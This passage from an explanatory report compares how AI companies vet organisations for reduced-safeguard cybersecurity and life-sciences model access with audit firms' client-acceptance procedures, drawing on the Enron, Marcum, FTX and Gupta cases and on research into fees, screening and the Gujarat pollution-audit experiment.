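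Anthropic therefore vets the organisation and relies on it to vet many of the people. Applicants for Red Team Access must attest that they carry out background checks and that their staff work on devices the organisation controls. An attestation is the applicant's own word, like the statements that managers give an auditor. Anthropic can enforce some other conditions in software. For example, a Red Team workspace in the Console stays inactive until an administrator turns off API keys, the long passwords that let a program use the model.

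The requirements for Defense Access are currently lighter. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will need sign-in methods that resist phishing, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Anthropic also requires customers in the programme to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, the default period is 30 days. Organisations that already have an exemption can use the programme for internal work without data retention. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run automated monitoring on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there.

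OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval, which does not include permission to have no data stored. A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with that permission generally also needs an arrangement called Private Safety Processing. Both companies seem to recognise that approving a customer is less useful if they cannot see what the customer does afterwards.

### Security firms that work for clients

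A penetration testing firm attacks systems that belong to other people, so it needs more than tier membership under Anthropic's rules. Membership covers only work on the organisation's own systems and permitted independent research into security flaws. The firm needs a separate approval for each service or product it offers to clients. Auditors similarly distinguish between accepting a client and accepting an engagement, but Anthropic approves each type of service rather than each job.

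The firm can register a managed service, in which its own staff use the model and review the finished work before clients receive it. It can also register a defensive product if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. Both require a company officer to sign off, and the target review time is about a week. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. A firm can be removed from the programme for serving customers without approval.

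Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the distinction. Someone with direct access can try to steer the model towards harm, while someone who receives only a patch has much less to work with. If this is right, a provider can reach many people it has never vetted by vetting the firm in between and restricting what that firm can pass on. It would still have to trust the firm to keep to the arrangement.

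OpenAI bans customers from reselling Daybreak or passing it on to outsiders. Its position on hired testers is less clear. The OpenAI overview allows a customer to test systems it does not own if it has explicit authorisation, but the onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use. Both descriptions seem to cover ordinary penetration testing. OpenAI has a Daybreak Partner Program for externally facing work, so a testing firm would be wise to ask before it applies whether its work counts as internal use or as externally facing.

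Neither company says publicly that it checks the system owner's permission for a particular test. Customers promise that they have permission, and Anthropic asks some applicants to confirm that they obtain it for every test. This leaves a gap in the payroll case, but requiring a signed letter before every test would be slow, and a criminal could forge one.

### After a refusal

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. Those who request a higher tier but qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues. Applicants cannot edit or cancel a submitted application, but they can download a copy with the terms, so the customer can also have part of what auditors would call the acceptance file.

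The one-week wait before reapplying is short. That suits an honest applicant who used the wrong account or forgot a certificate, and Anthropic recommends reapplying when the applicant has stronger evidence. It also lets a dishonest applicant quickly try again with better documents. An audit partner who had turned down a company would want to compare the old papers with the new ones, and an AI company could do the same quite easily if it keeps both. Anthropic does not publish whether its reviewers do this.

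Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw an approved customer's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. These steps depend on the customer's behaviour, so a change of owners would not prompt them.

### The life sciences

Biology has a similar dual-use problem, because knowledge that helps design a treatment may also help make a weapon. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets researchers apply for access to advanced capabilities, and vetted organisations can get Mythos 5.2 through it. As with the cybersecurity programme, Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default. Approval in one subject does not carry over to another, so a security team in the Cyber Verification Program is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

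OpenAI restricts its equivalent to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, it considers their governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. OpenAI calls this approach conservative and acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some researchers with good purposes.

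Looking at the institution makes sense here because a laboratory that handles dangerous organisms normally has rules, locked rooms and staff who supervise the work, all of which a provider can ask about. A freelance security researcher may have nothing comparable to show. But a good scientist at a small institution may find it hard to get access.

Some verification of scientists has a more commercial purpose. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a team plan for principal investigators, the scientists who lead laboratories, at academic and nonprofit institutions. Investigators whom Anthropic has verified can add the other researchers in their laboratories. The check establishes who qualifies for the plan, not whether everyone in the laboratory can safely be given a less restricted model.

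### Cloud platforms and company owners

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval. To join the Cyber Verification Program, customers of these cloud companies apply to Anthropic, link their cloud account and run a command to verify that they are its administrator. Some smaller platforms built on Claude can also enrol their users, who then apply to Anthropic for Defense or Red Team Access.

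A registration number shows that a company exists, but establishing who owns it takes more work. Since September 2025, Anthropic's general terms have barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, such as China. The rule covers ordinary customers as well as those who want reduced safeguards. It checks only where a company's owners are based, so a company run by a convicted fraudster would pass if its owners were in a country Anthropic serves.

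### The audit steps and the AI programmes compared

An audit firm has to assess its own competence to do the work, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly assess the customer's competence. The provider's competence also matters, because its reviewers need to know enough about penetration testing to judge a test report.

In the table, "not published" means the company does not describe the step in its public account of the programme, though it may still carry out the step.

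| Step | Audit firm | Daybreak | Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No separate identity check in the PCAOB's acceptance paragraphs; listed companies file public reports | Government ID for the applicant; business verification by Persona | Photo ID and possibly a selfie; legal name, address and registration number for organisations |
| Ownership | Recent changes of owner and the reasons for them | Not published | Not published for the programme; Anthropic's general ownership rule is separate |
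| Integrity | Managers' backgrounds, press reports, past restatements | "Trust verification" and a suitability check; criteria not published | Customer attests to background checks on staff in the two higher tiers; checks on the organisation's own honesty not published |
| Previous provider | Questions to the previous auditor | Not published | Not published |
| Competence | The firm's own expertise in the client's business | Applicant may have to describe its cybersecurity capabilities | Certificates, accreditations, published work or test reports for Red Team Access |
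| Provider's capacity | Partner's workload, available staff and specialists | Not published | Limits on users per customer; any limit based on Anthropic's own staffing not published |
| Independence | Threshold test of financial, business and personal ties | Not published | Not published |
| Approval | Designed by each firm, often with senior sign-off for riskier clients | Separate decisions for Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber; who decides within OpenAI not published | Separate decisions by tier, with the US government involved in the highest; who decides within Anthropic not published |
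| Conditions | Engagement letter, extra audit procedures, monitoring plans | Internal use only, account security, duty to report changed facts | Security controls, user limits, data retention, separate approval for client work |
| Periodic review | A new decision for each year's audit | Schedule not published; OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time | Schedule not published; Anthropic can review access when it sees a violation |

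## How did client screening fail at audit firms?

Arthur Andersen, Marcum, Prager Metis and KPMG South Africa all had procedures for deciding whether to take or keep a client. All four still made decisions that ended in a collapse, a scandal or a penalty, which is why their files became public. Auditors do not publish lists of the companies they turned away or the risky clients they kept without trouble, so we can't estimate from these cases how often screening fails. The files do show in unusual detail what went wrong at these firms.

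### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron was an energy company that had moved from pipelines and power plants into trading energy contracts. When it collapsed in December 2001, it was the seventh largest company in the United States, with more than $100 billion in gross revenues. A U.S. Senate subcommittee investigated Enron's board, and its July 2002 report quotes many of Andersen's internal documents.

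Andersen graded each client's risk once a year, as most large audit firms did. It put Enron in its "Maximum" category in 1999 and 2000. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron work, signed the 2000 analysis along with four other partners. They rated both the pressures on Enron's managers and the risk in its accounting as "Very Significant". The analyses also mentioned "form over substance transactions", meaning deals whose economic effect differs from what their paperwork suggests.

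According to the subcommittee, audit firms do this analysis to understand each client and judge how much work the audit will take. A high rating was therefore a reason to do more work on the audit, and two Maximum ratings in a row evidently did not oblige Andersen to drop the client.

On 5 February 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron. Another partner, Michael Jones, summarised the discussion the next day in an email to Duncan and a colleague on the Enron team. The partners had talked about:

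- the conflict of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, who also managed a fund called LJM that did business with Enron, and how much he earned from it;
- whether the LJM deals were large enough to matter to Enron's reported income, and how much they kept off its balance sheet;
- how Enron disclosed these deals, what its board thought of them, and whether Andersen had tested them well enough to understand them;
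- Enron's "mark-to-market" earnings, which came from changes in the estimated value of its contracts and which the email called "intelligent gambling";
- Enron's dependence on completing deals to meet its financial targets, and its aggressive way of structuring them where few specific rules existed.

Andersen decided to keep Enron as a client because the firm appeared to have "the appropriate people and processes in place" to serve it and manage the engagement's risks.

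The subcommittee's excerpt from the email contains no fee figure. CNN Money (2002) reported that the email mentioned $100 million in possible fees and that this was "a primary consideration". Fox News (2015) gives the same figure as an annual amount. The stated reason for the decision was Andersen's people and processes, so it is hard to know how much the fees swayed the partners. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told NBC that Enron accounted for "a fraction of 1 percent" of the fees of a $10 billion organisation, CFO reported. But $100 million would be exactly 1 percent of the $10 billion he cited, and Enron surely mattered more to the partners who worked for it than to the firm as a whole.

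Andersen described the meeting as a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. That seems fair, which should worry anyone who designs such procedures. Senior people attended and discussed many of the right risks, but they focused their conclusion on whether Andersen could manage its own exposure. They also needed to decide whether they could trust the managers of a company whose finance chief stood on both sides of its deals.

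It is less clear how much of the partners' unease reached Enron's board. On 12 February, a week after the meeting, Andersen presented to Enron's audit committee. A handwritten note from the presentation records that accounting rules had "not kept up" with Enron's practices in several areas. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's former chairman, later testified that when members asked Andersen how it felt about the transactions, "the usual expression was one of comfort". Jaedicke was defending his own conduct, and the U.S. Senate subcommittee found that Andersen had regularly warned the audit committee about high-risk accounting. But when Andersen told the committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's practices were at the edge of what was acceptable, it did not press for any change.

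Andersen had another chance to reconsider that August, when Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, raised her concerns with someone at the firm. That person wrote that she "appeared to have some good questions" and called an emergency meeting that included Duncan. Those present agreed to consult the firm's legal adviser, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices*. In October, Enron cut its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion because of an accounting method that Andersen had recommended and then decided was wrong. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December, ten months after Andersen's partners had voted to keep it as a client.

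A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing the SEC's investigation. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm as an auditor. The case concerned destroyed documents, so it did not settle whether the February decision had been reasonable.

### Marcum and the blank-cheque companies

Marcum's trouble came from hundreds of small clients. Most were special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which sell shares to the public and then look for a business to buy. More than 860 SPACs listed in the United States in 2020 and 2021, and Marcum audited over 400 of them, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Marcum LLP* (2023).

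The firm accepted eight new SPAC clients in March 2020 and 159 in March 2021. Its total rose from 113 SPAC clients in September 2020 to 882 in June 2021, including prospects that had received only a draft engagement letter. It later rejected none of those prospects.

Marcum's policy required a Client Acceptance Committee to approve every new public company client, but the committee did not consider whether the firm had enough people to do the work. The partners who proposed the clients did not consider this adequately either, because they assumed that someone could arrange the staffing later and that they would not have to stay on as the partner in charge.

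The PCAOB's *In the Matter of Marcum LLP* (2023) reports that during 2020 and 2021, Marcum rejected new SPAC clients only if its acceptance process had found a problem with the firm's independence. Independence is the part of client acceptance with the most precise rules.

In 2021, one Marcum partner led the audits of 75 public companies, and another was the quality reviewer for 118. In March, the first partner billed about 80 hours a week. Marcum also had too few managers for its SPAC work that month, so on some engagements the partner also did the manager's job, which removed a layer of review.

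Marcum's leaders knew about the strain. At the start of February 2021, a partner in the national office told them that managers in the SPAC practice were working "90+ hour weeks" and that many were at "their breaking point". Marcum accepted 114 new SPAC clients that month, a record. At the start of March, the same partner warned that the firm was setting itself up "to fail at our own policies", and Marcum broke its record again that month. The PCAOB had also taken action against Marcum in both 2019 and 2020 over quality control failures concerning independence and client acceptance.

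Marcum also weakened its integrity checks for SPACs. It normally required background reports on a company's key people, including the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the chair of the audit committee, and the acceptance committee read these before it decided. For SPACs, Marcum asked only for a form in which those people authorised a background check and disclosed any relevant facts themselves. Staff added a cursory internet search, without guidance on how to do it. The full reports could arrive later, as long as the team reviewed them before the SPAC listed.

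Marcum never wrote this exception into a policy document and relied on each audit team to follow it. The firm checked the files once, in July 2021, and found that more than a third of the SPACs that had already listed were missing at least one required report. This is the closest figure to a failure rate in any of the four cases, but it measures missing paperwork at one firm, not how many of the SPACs had dishonest managers.

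The damage to the audits themselves is harder to measure. Between October 2020 and early June 2021, the number of audit files that Marcum had not finalised within the required 45 days rose from 23 to 687. Staff memos repeatedly blamed the volume of SPACs, which ties the delays fairly directly to the firm's acceptance of clients. 164 current and former SPAC clients also corrected their published accounts, and in most cases Marcum's teams did not consult anyone about the correction. The PCAOB criticised this but did not find that overwork had caused the original errors.

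Marcum settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $10 million to the SEC (2023) and $3 million to the PCAOB, and had to hire an independent consultant. The PCAOB also made it appoint a chief quality officer with no recent ties to the firm, reporting to a new oversight committee with at least one outside member. The SEC's enforcement director said Marcum had neglected its role as a gatekeeper "in service to its own growth" (quoted by the law firm Norris McLaughlin). A former national leader of Marcum's assurance practice later agreed to pay $75,000 and accepted a three-year ban from leadership roles at registered accounting firms, according to Compliance Week's *SEC fines former Marcum partner for causing control failures*.

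Most of these SPACs might have been acceptable clients for a firm with enough staff. Marcum assessed them one at a time, and a single shell company with few transactions probably never seemed like too much work. The work also grew after Marcum accepted a client, because a listed SPAC needs annual audits and quarterly reviews, which took substantially more hours than the pre-listing audit. A firm can spot this kind of problem only by adding up all the work it has already committed to.

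### Prager Metis and FTX

FTX was one of the world's largest crypto trading platforms. It collapsed in November 2022, after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and other executives had diverted billions of dollars of customers' money, largely through his trading firm, Alameda. The accounting firm Prager Metis had given FTX two clean audit opinions. The SEC (2024) sued Prager Metis, which settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The account below is therefore the SEC's, and no court has tested it.

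A Prager Metis partner met Bankman-Fried in late January 2021. FTX wanted audited accounts because it was raising money from investors and planned to sell shares to the public, but it had failed to find a firm willing to audit it. The partner held a kick-off meeting with FTX around 8 February, before his firm had decided whether to accept the client. FTX signed the engagement letter on 17 February.

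During those weeks other partners objected that this was a complicated first audit on a tight schedule in the firm's busiest season, that the client was high-risk, and that the firm had too little experience with crypto companies. They understood from FTX that it had almost no internal financial reporting. After the first meeting, one partner emailed that billions of dollars of assets and significant transactions with related parties appeared to be missing from the records. The related parties turned out to matter most, because they included Alameda.

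Prager Metis's written policy was to accept a client only after determining that it had the competence, time and resources to do the work. The engagement partner had only recently gained some limited experience in the industry, and some partners doubted whether he was qualified, but the firm never properly assessed him. He conceded that staffing would be "somewhat on the fly" and brought in two outside contractors, but they had not audited a trading platform of this size and complexity either. According to the SEC, he pushed the acceptance process ahead "as if it were a formality".

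FTX gave the auditors documents showing customers wiring cash to Alameda's bank accounts. Anyone who understood them would have wanted to know whether Alameda kept that money separate from its own. The engagement partner later said he thought the cash went straight "into the blockchain", the shared digital ledger that records crypto transactions. The team had the evidence but did not understand it, so asking the client more questions would not have fixed the problem.

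In January 2022 the firm began a second audit without substantively reviewing whether to keep FTX as a client or whether the audit team was now competent. During 2021 Alameda's debt to FTX had grown from nothing to $1.2 billion, about 44% of FTX's total assets. The auditors accepted a confirmation of the debt that Bankman-Fried had signed on Alameda's behalf. A proper continuance review in January might not have caught the debt, since the team may have received the figure only later, but it could at least have established whether the partner had learned how the exchange worked. By May, the partner was telling the firm's marketing team that "we need to leverage our relationship" with Bankman-Fried.

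The SEC (2024) announced that Prager Metis had agreed to pay $745,000 over the FTX audits and to accept restrictions on taking new audit clients. The firm paid about $1.2 million more to settle a separate case about its independence.

*In the Matter of Francis Decker, CPA* (2026), an SEC order dated 8 April, barred the FTX engagement partner from practising before the commission as an accountant. He may apply for reinstatement after two years. Decker also settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order treats his acceptance of FTX as "a foundational failure" that led to the later ones. It describes his conduct as negligent and does not repeat the allegation that colleagues had warned him.

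According to the order, the auditing standards that applied to FTX required the engagement partner to be satisfied that the firm had followed its acceptance procedures and reached an appropriate conclusion. Decker wanted the client and, as engagement partner, also had to confirm that accepting it was right. The firm could have had someone else confirm this as well. Several partners objected to FTX, but none of them stopped the engagement.

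### KPMG South Africa and the Guptas

The Gupta brothers were businessmen and friends of Jacob Zuma, then South Africa's president. Critics accused them of improperly influencing government contracts, which they and Zuma denied, according to Engineering News' *KPMG South Africa shakes out top management over Gupta scandal*. KPMG South Africa audited companies in the Gupta group and gave them tax advice.

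In its statement of 15 September 2017, KPMG said its international organisation had investigated and found no evidence of illegal behaviour or corruption by partners or staff, but that some of the work had fallen "considerably short" of the firm's standards. KPMG had help from independent legal advisers, but it was investigating part of its own network, so its denials are weaker evidence than its admissions, which it had no obvious reason to invent.

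KPMG South Africa's clearest admission, in a statement that Bizcommunity carried, was that it should have resigned before March 2016 and stopped working for the Gupta companies sooner. It based this on "publicly-available information", which the partners could have found in newspapers without a confidential source or a forensic search.

The firm said it had been "too slow to recognise the wider public interest", given the political situation in South Africa, and agreed that it needed to change its acceptance and continuance procedures to take account of this. If a procedure concentrates on whether the firm may legally do the work and whether the client's accounts look right, it can pass a client whose main problem is what its owners are allegedly doing to the government.

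Four KPMG partners had also attended a Gupta family wedding. The Mail & Guardian reported that the investigation found no breach of the auditor independence rules, but that the firm accepted the partners should not have gone. KPMG also identified a series of misrepresentations the Guptas made while it was advising them on tax. The partners may not have recognised these at the time, so the misrepresentations are weaker evidence of a missed warning than the press coverage is.

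In *Statement from John Veihmeyer, Chairman KPMG International* (2017), Veihmeyer apologised for failings "in the decisions made, over time, to continue working for the Guptas". The statement describes a series of decisions, unlike Andersen's single bad meeting. A firm that renews a client every year can easily compare this year's news with last year's, find only a small change, and never ask whether it would accept the same client today.

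The harm done by the delay is hard to estimate. KPMG's last audit opinions for the group covered financial years that ended in February 2015, so if KPMG should have left in late 2015, it may not have signed any opinion that it would otherwise have refused. The companies would still have had the benefit of its name for several more months. By September 2017 KPMG had replaced its South African leadership, and according to its *Guptas & SARS* (2017) it was reviewing the whole South African client portfolio to make sure it was working with "the right people".

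### Four types of failure

The mistakes fall into four types, and some firms made more than one. The table pairs each type with a change that might have helped, though nobody has tested these changes on the cases.

| Type of failure | Examples | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Facts not sought | Marcum approved SPACs before it had background reports on their managers | No approval until the evidence is in the file |
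| Facts known and discounted | Andersen discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and stayed; Prager Metis went ahead despite its partners' objections | A decision-maker who does not gain from the client, and a written answer to each objection |
| Capacity ignored | Marcum did not count its available staff; Prager Metis did not assess its knowledge of crypto | A limit on total work, and a separate test of expertise |
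| Exit delayed | KPMG South Africa kept working for the Guptas as public allegations grew | Events that force a new decision, with a deadline for making it |

Many of the failures in these four cases involved facts that the firm knew and discounted, but this may partly reflect how such cases become public. A regulator can build a strong case from an email in which a partner warns of disaster, but a firm that never looked for the facts has no such email. If a client deceived a careful firm with forged documents, the regulator may have nobody at the firm to punish. Failure to seek facts and deception by clients could therefore both be more common than these cases suggest.

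A failure to seek facts is the easiest to correct, because a system can refuse to open an account until a document arrives. AI companies already do this with identity checks. But requiring a form is less effective when it relies on people to report their own problems, because dishonest applicants will sign it too. Marcum's SPAC form had this weakness, as do the attestations that Anthropic collects from Red Team applicants.

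Andersen's partners already had plenty of evidence, so more would have done little. They reassured themselves that the firm could control the risk once it had the client. An AI company could likewise accept a doubtful customer because it expects its monitoring to catch any misuse, and sometimes it will be right. A company that reasons this way should have to name the misuse it expects to detect and say how quickly it would act, because it could say "we have the right processes" about any customer.

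Capacity means being able to handle the volume of work and having the expertise to do it. Marcum knew how to audit a SPAC but had promised too many audits, while Prager Metis had one large client that its team did not understand. An AI company could fail in either way. Anthropic's current delays in reviewing Red Team applications annoy applicants, but they are a healthier response to demand than Marcum's, which was to accept clients first and then fall behind on the audits.

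Leaving a client too late is a different mistake from accepting the wrong one, since the original decision may have been sound. Auditors have some excuse for hesitating, because the client needs another auditor, the work may be half done, and a resignation is public. An AI company can suspend an account in minutes, which should make it quicker to act. But being able to suspend accounts quickly could also make it less careful about whom it approves, and it helps little if nobody is responsible for noticing that a customer has changed. The press had reported the allegations against the Guptas. A customer in that position might never send a suspicious prompt, so a provider that monitored only its own traffic would have no reason to review the account.

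## How did fees and growth bend the decision?

The partners who took on FTX and hundreds of SPACs had reasons to want the work. Researchers have studied whether such reasons generally change decisions, using experiments with audit partners and the records of individual firms. Much of this evidence dates from before 2005, and it reflects better on auditors than the scandals do.

### Where the pressure comes from

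The most obvious pressure comes from a client that pays a large share of an office's fees. Suppose an office earns $20 million a year and one manufacturer pays $5 million of that. If the manufacturer leaves, the office may have to lay people off, and its partners know this when they decide whether to keep the client. The loss may barely affect the firm as a whole.

Partners' pay can make this worse. A partner whose pay rises with the fees she brings in gains from a new client this year, but a scandal may take several years to emerge, and her colleagues will share the cost. Growth targets put similar pressure on everyone. Ayers et al. (1998), in *Potential differences between engagement and risk review partners*, describe the mixed messages partners receive to win more audits but avoid overly risky ones. A partner can show within a quarter that she has won more audits, but it may take years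 to learn whether they were too risky.

Spending weeks on a bid may also make a partner reluctant to turn the client down, though this pressure seems to be the least studied.

Finally, a partner might accept an unattractive audit in the hope of selling the client tax advice or a new computer system later. Asare and colleagues tested this in an experiment just before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the consulting that US auditors may sell to their audit clients. Parlier's 2019 dissertation, *The Client Acceptance and Retention Process*, reports that partners in the experiment were less willing to accept clients whose managers had low integrity, and that the prospect of consulting work did not change this. The result is reassuring, but the partners had no real consulting fees at stake.

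### Refuse the client, or charge more?

An audit firm can turn away a client it finds risky, or it can take the client and adapt by raising the fee, planning more tests or assigning more experienced staff. *Client-Acceptance Decisions* (Johnstone, 2000) tested which of these partners do, using an experiment with 137 highly experienced audit partners. As Johnstone expected, the partners assessed the client's risks, such as weak finances or poor internal controls, and estimated whether the firm would lose money through an unprofitable audit or a lawsuit. They screened out clients on both grounds. She also expected them to use higher fees and extra work to make doubtful clients acceptable, but they did not.

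Johnstone's earlier dissertation, *Risk, strategy, and the client acceptance decision* (1997), suggests why. Partners treated deciding whether to accept a client and deciding what terms to offer as separate tasks, so a partner could propose a high fee for a risky client without the fee making her more willing to accept the client. That separation seems a good habit, because the procedure should guard against fees large enough to change the decision.

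Real decisions looked a little different. Zehms and Bedard (2006), in *Risk Management in Client Acceptance Decisions*, used one firm's records of clients it had considered. (Zehms is Johnstone's later surname, and the study first appeared in 2003.) The firm was less likely to accept a prospect if it showed signs of fraud or error, might go out of business, or had publicly traded shares. But the firm's plans for the audit softened these effects, and the plan that mattered depended on the risk:

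- A higher billing rate went with more acceptances of companies that might fail and of publicly traded ones.
- Assigning specialists went with more acceptances of companies with fraud or error risks.

Suppose the firm accepts 90 of every 100 ordinary prospects but only 60 of every 100 that might go bankrupt. If it planned to charge those riskier companies more, it might accept 75 of every 100.

The distinction between the two plans is sensible. A higher rate compensates the firm for the risk that a failed client's shareholders will sue, but it doesn't help the shareholders unless the firm spends the money on a better audit. A fraud specialist might find the fraud. However, the records show only what was planned, and a partner who wants a client approved has an incentive to list a specialist on the form whether or not one will work on the audit.

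Johnstone and Bedard (2004), in *Audit Firm Portfolio Management Decisions*, then looked at which clients a large firm took, kept and dropped. The firm tended to drop its riskier clients, and its new clients were less risky than those it kept. The gap in risk between kept and dropped clients was larger than the gap between kept and new ones. Decisions to keep or drop clients therefore seem to have separated risky clients from safe ones more than decisions to accept new clients did, perhaps because the firm knew its existing clients better. Audit risk, roughly the chance of giving a clean opinion on wrong accounts, influenced these decisions more than the client's financial health did. Pricing had no detectable effect once the researchers allowed for risk.

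Other single-firm studies in Parlier's review complicate this. Hackenbrack and Hogan found that a Big 6 firm was less likely to keep clients over five years if the initial audit had brought in less than budgeted. In an earlier study of bids, Johnstone and Bedard found that a firm could generally charge a premium to prospects with signs of fraud or other risks.

Firms refuse some risky clients and charge others more, and they can also drop a client over a poor fee. Evidence of fraud or error counts against a prospective client more consistently than a low fee does. But each of these archival results comes from a single firm that agreed to share its records, and a firm with something to hide would be less likely to agree.

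### What partners do with the written procedure

*The Difficult Client-Acceptance Decision in Canadian Audit Firms* (Gendron, 2001) examined what happens before someone fills in the form, which statistics on decisions can't show. It studied three of the Big 6 firms in Canada. All three had written policies and decision aids to guide partners through the risks, but partners relied heavily on informal conversations and adapted the policies to each case. At one firm, commercial considerations significantly influenced the process. At the other two, partners mostly acted as the profession says they should, which Gendron thought was at odds with regulators' worries at the time.

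Some flexibility is useful, since a questionnaire can't anticipate every unusual company. But Parlier notes from Gendron's interviews that partners at one firm tended to make sure a prospect would be accepted before they entered its details into the decision aid. The software then recorded a decision that people had already made. This should worry anyone who relies on forms, because an inspector who read only the completed ones would see a firm that followed its procedure every time.

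Almost two decades later, Parlier did her own interviews at five firms. She spoke to partners who helped write the acceptance rules and to partners in local offices who had to apply them. The two groups disagreed about which procedures were important, and so did individual partners within the same firm. A firm's written policy is therefore a poor guide to what its partners will look at.

### What a firm's clients say about the firm

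If audit firms differ in how choosy they are, their clients should differ too. Cook, Kowaleski and colleagues (2019) examined this among US broker-dealers, all of which must be audited, in *Auditors are Known by the Companies They Keep*. They used public records on more than 1.2 million financial advisers to work out what share of each broker-dealer's advisers had a history of misconduct, such as selling unsuitable investments. At the typical broker-dealer, the share was 12%.

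The researchers sorted broker-dealers into thirds by misconduct, and audit offices into thirds by the misconduct of their existing clients. If misconduct made no difference to who hired whom, about 31% of the worst third of broker-dealers would have ended up with the cleanest third of audit offices. Only 19.5% did. Size matters a lot in these pairings because a tiny audit firm can't audit a giant broker-dealer. The researchers estimate that misconduct was 40% to 70% as important as size in explaining which auditor audited which client.

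Lawsuits probably don't explain the pattern. The researchers found only nine US cases against auditors of broker-dealers in 50 years, and the pattern persisted when they left out the kinds of misconduct most relevant to accounting fraud. They conclude that some auditors worry less than others about their reputation. One auditor with many high-misconduct clients advertised low prices, quick turnaround and a liberal policy on accepting clients.

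Two further results suggest that auditors do some of the choosing. When the cleanest audit offices took on the worst broker-dealers, the relationship ended about a year sooner than in the comparison group. And after a public website made advisers' records much easier to search in 2007, the clients of each audit office became more alike in their misconduct. The website gave auditors new information about clients without giving clients any about auditors. However, the financial crisis began soon afterwards and may also have contributed to the change.

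Broker-dealers that hired an auditor with high-misconduct clients also later committed more misconduct than their own records predicted. Cook and colleagues do not claim that the auditor caused this. A careful auditor may spot warning signs missing from public records or improve its clients' behaviour, or companies that intend to behave well may look for a careful auditor. It hardly matters to an outsider which explanation is right, because the later conduct of the customers a firm has approved is evidence about its screening. An AI company could publish the same kind of figure for its verification programme.

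### Does an important client get an easier audit?

To study how a large fee influences an auditor, researchers usually calculate the share of the auditor's income that comes from one client. That share depends on whose income they use. In a study of New Zealand companies, *Does client importance affect key audit matters reporting?*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate it for both the whole audit firm and the individual partner. The argument about Andersen's fees from Enron also depended on whose income the fees were compared with.

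In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) measured each client's size relative to the local office that audited it. They found no evidence that Big Five auditors reported more favourably on large clients than on smaller ones. If anything, the auditors were more conservative with large clients. A large client's failure can bring a larger lawsuit and worse publicity, and this risk seems to have outweighed the fee. The study predates the collapse of Enron, which was audited by Andersen, one of the Big Five. Enron's collapse does not refute the finding, because auditors can be careful with large clients on average and still fail catastrophically with one.

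Auditors do appear to lose business when their reputation suffers. According to research that Parlier reviews, when more of an auditor's clients have to correct their published accounts, its other clients become more likely to dismiss it. The effect is stronger for firms outside the Big 4.

But experiments have found conditions in which the wish to keep a client does affect auditors' judgement. Chang and Hwang varied both the riskiness of a client and the firm's incentives to keep it. Auditors generally refused to allow aggressive accounting by high-risk clients, but they allowed it when the client was only moderately risky and the firm had strong reasons to keep that client. In another experiment in Parlier's review, auditors were more inclined to trade concessions if the client was about to put the next year's audit out to bid.

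The Chang and Hwang result may explain why the research looks so mixed. Almost any firm would refuse an obviously dishonest client without a rule, and a harmless client causes no trouble whatever the fee. Fees can sway the decision most when a reasonable person could decide either way, and averages across all of a firm's clients will tend to hide this effect.

### The Gujarat experiment

None of these studies changed how auditors are paid, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) did. The four economists worked for two years with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the auditors measured pollution.

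Since 1996, industrial plants with high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and send the regulator a report. Plants in the ordinary system paid about $480 on average, at the study's exchange rate. That was well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, and some auditors evidently didn't do that work.

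The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them into a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
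4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants in the old system. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, but the surprise checks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, where a reading looks legal but not suspiciously low. Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

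The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, and the estimate shrinks by almost half if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity,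 mainly for them, so better reports gave them the most reason to change.

### Why the experiment does not show who should pay

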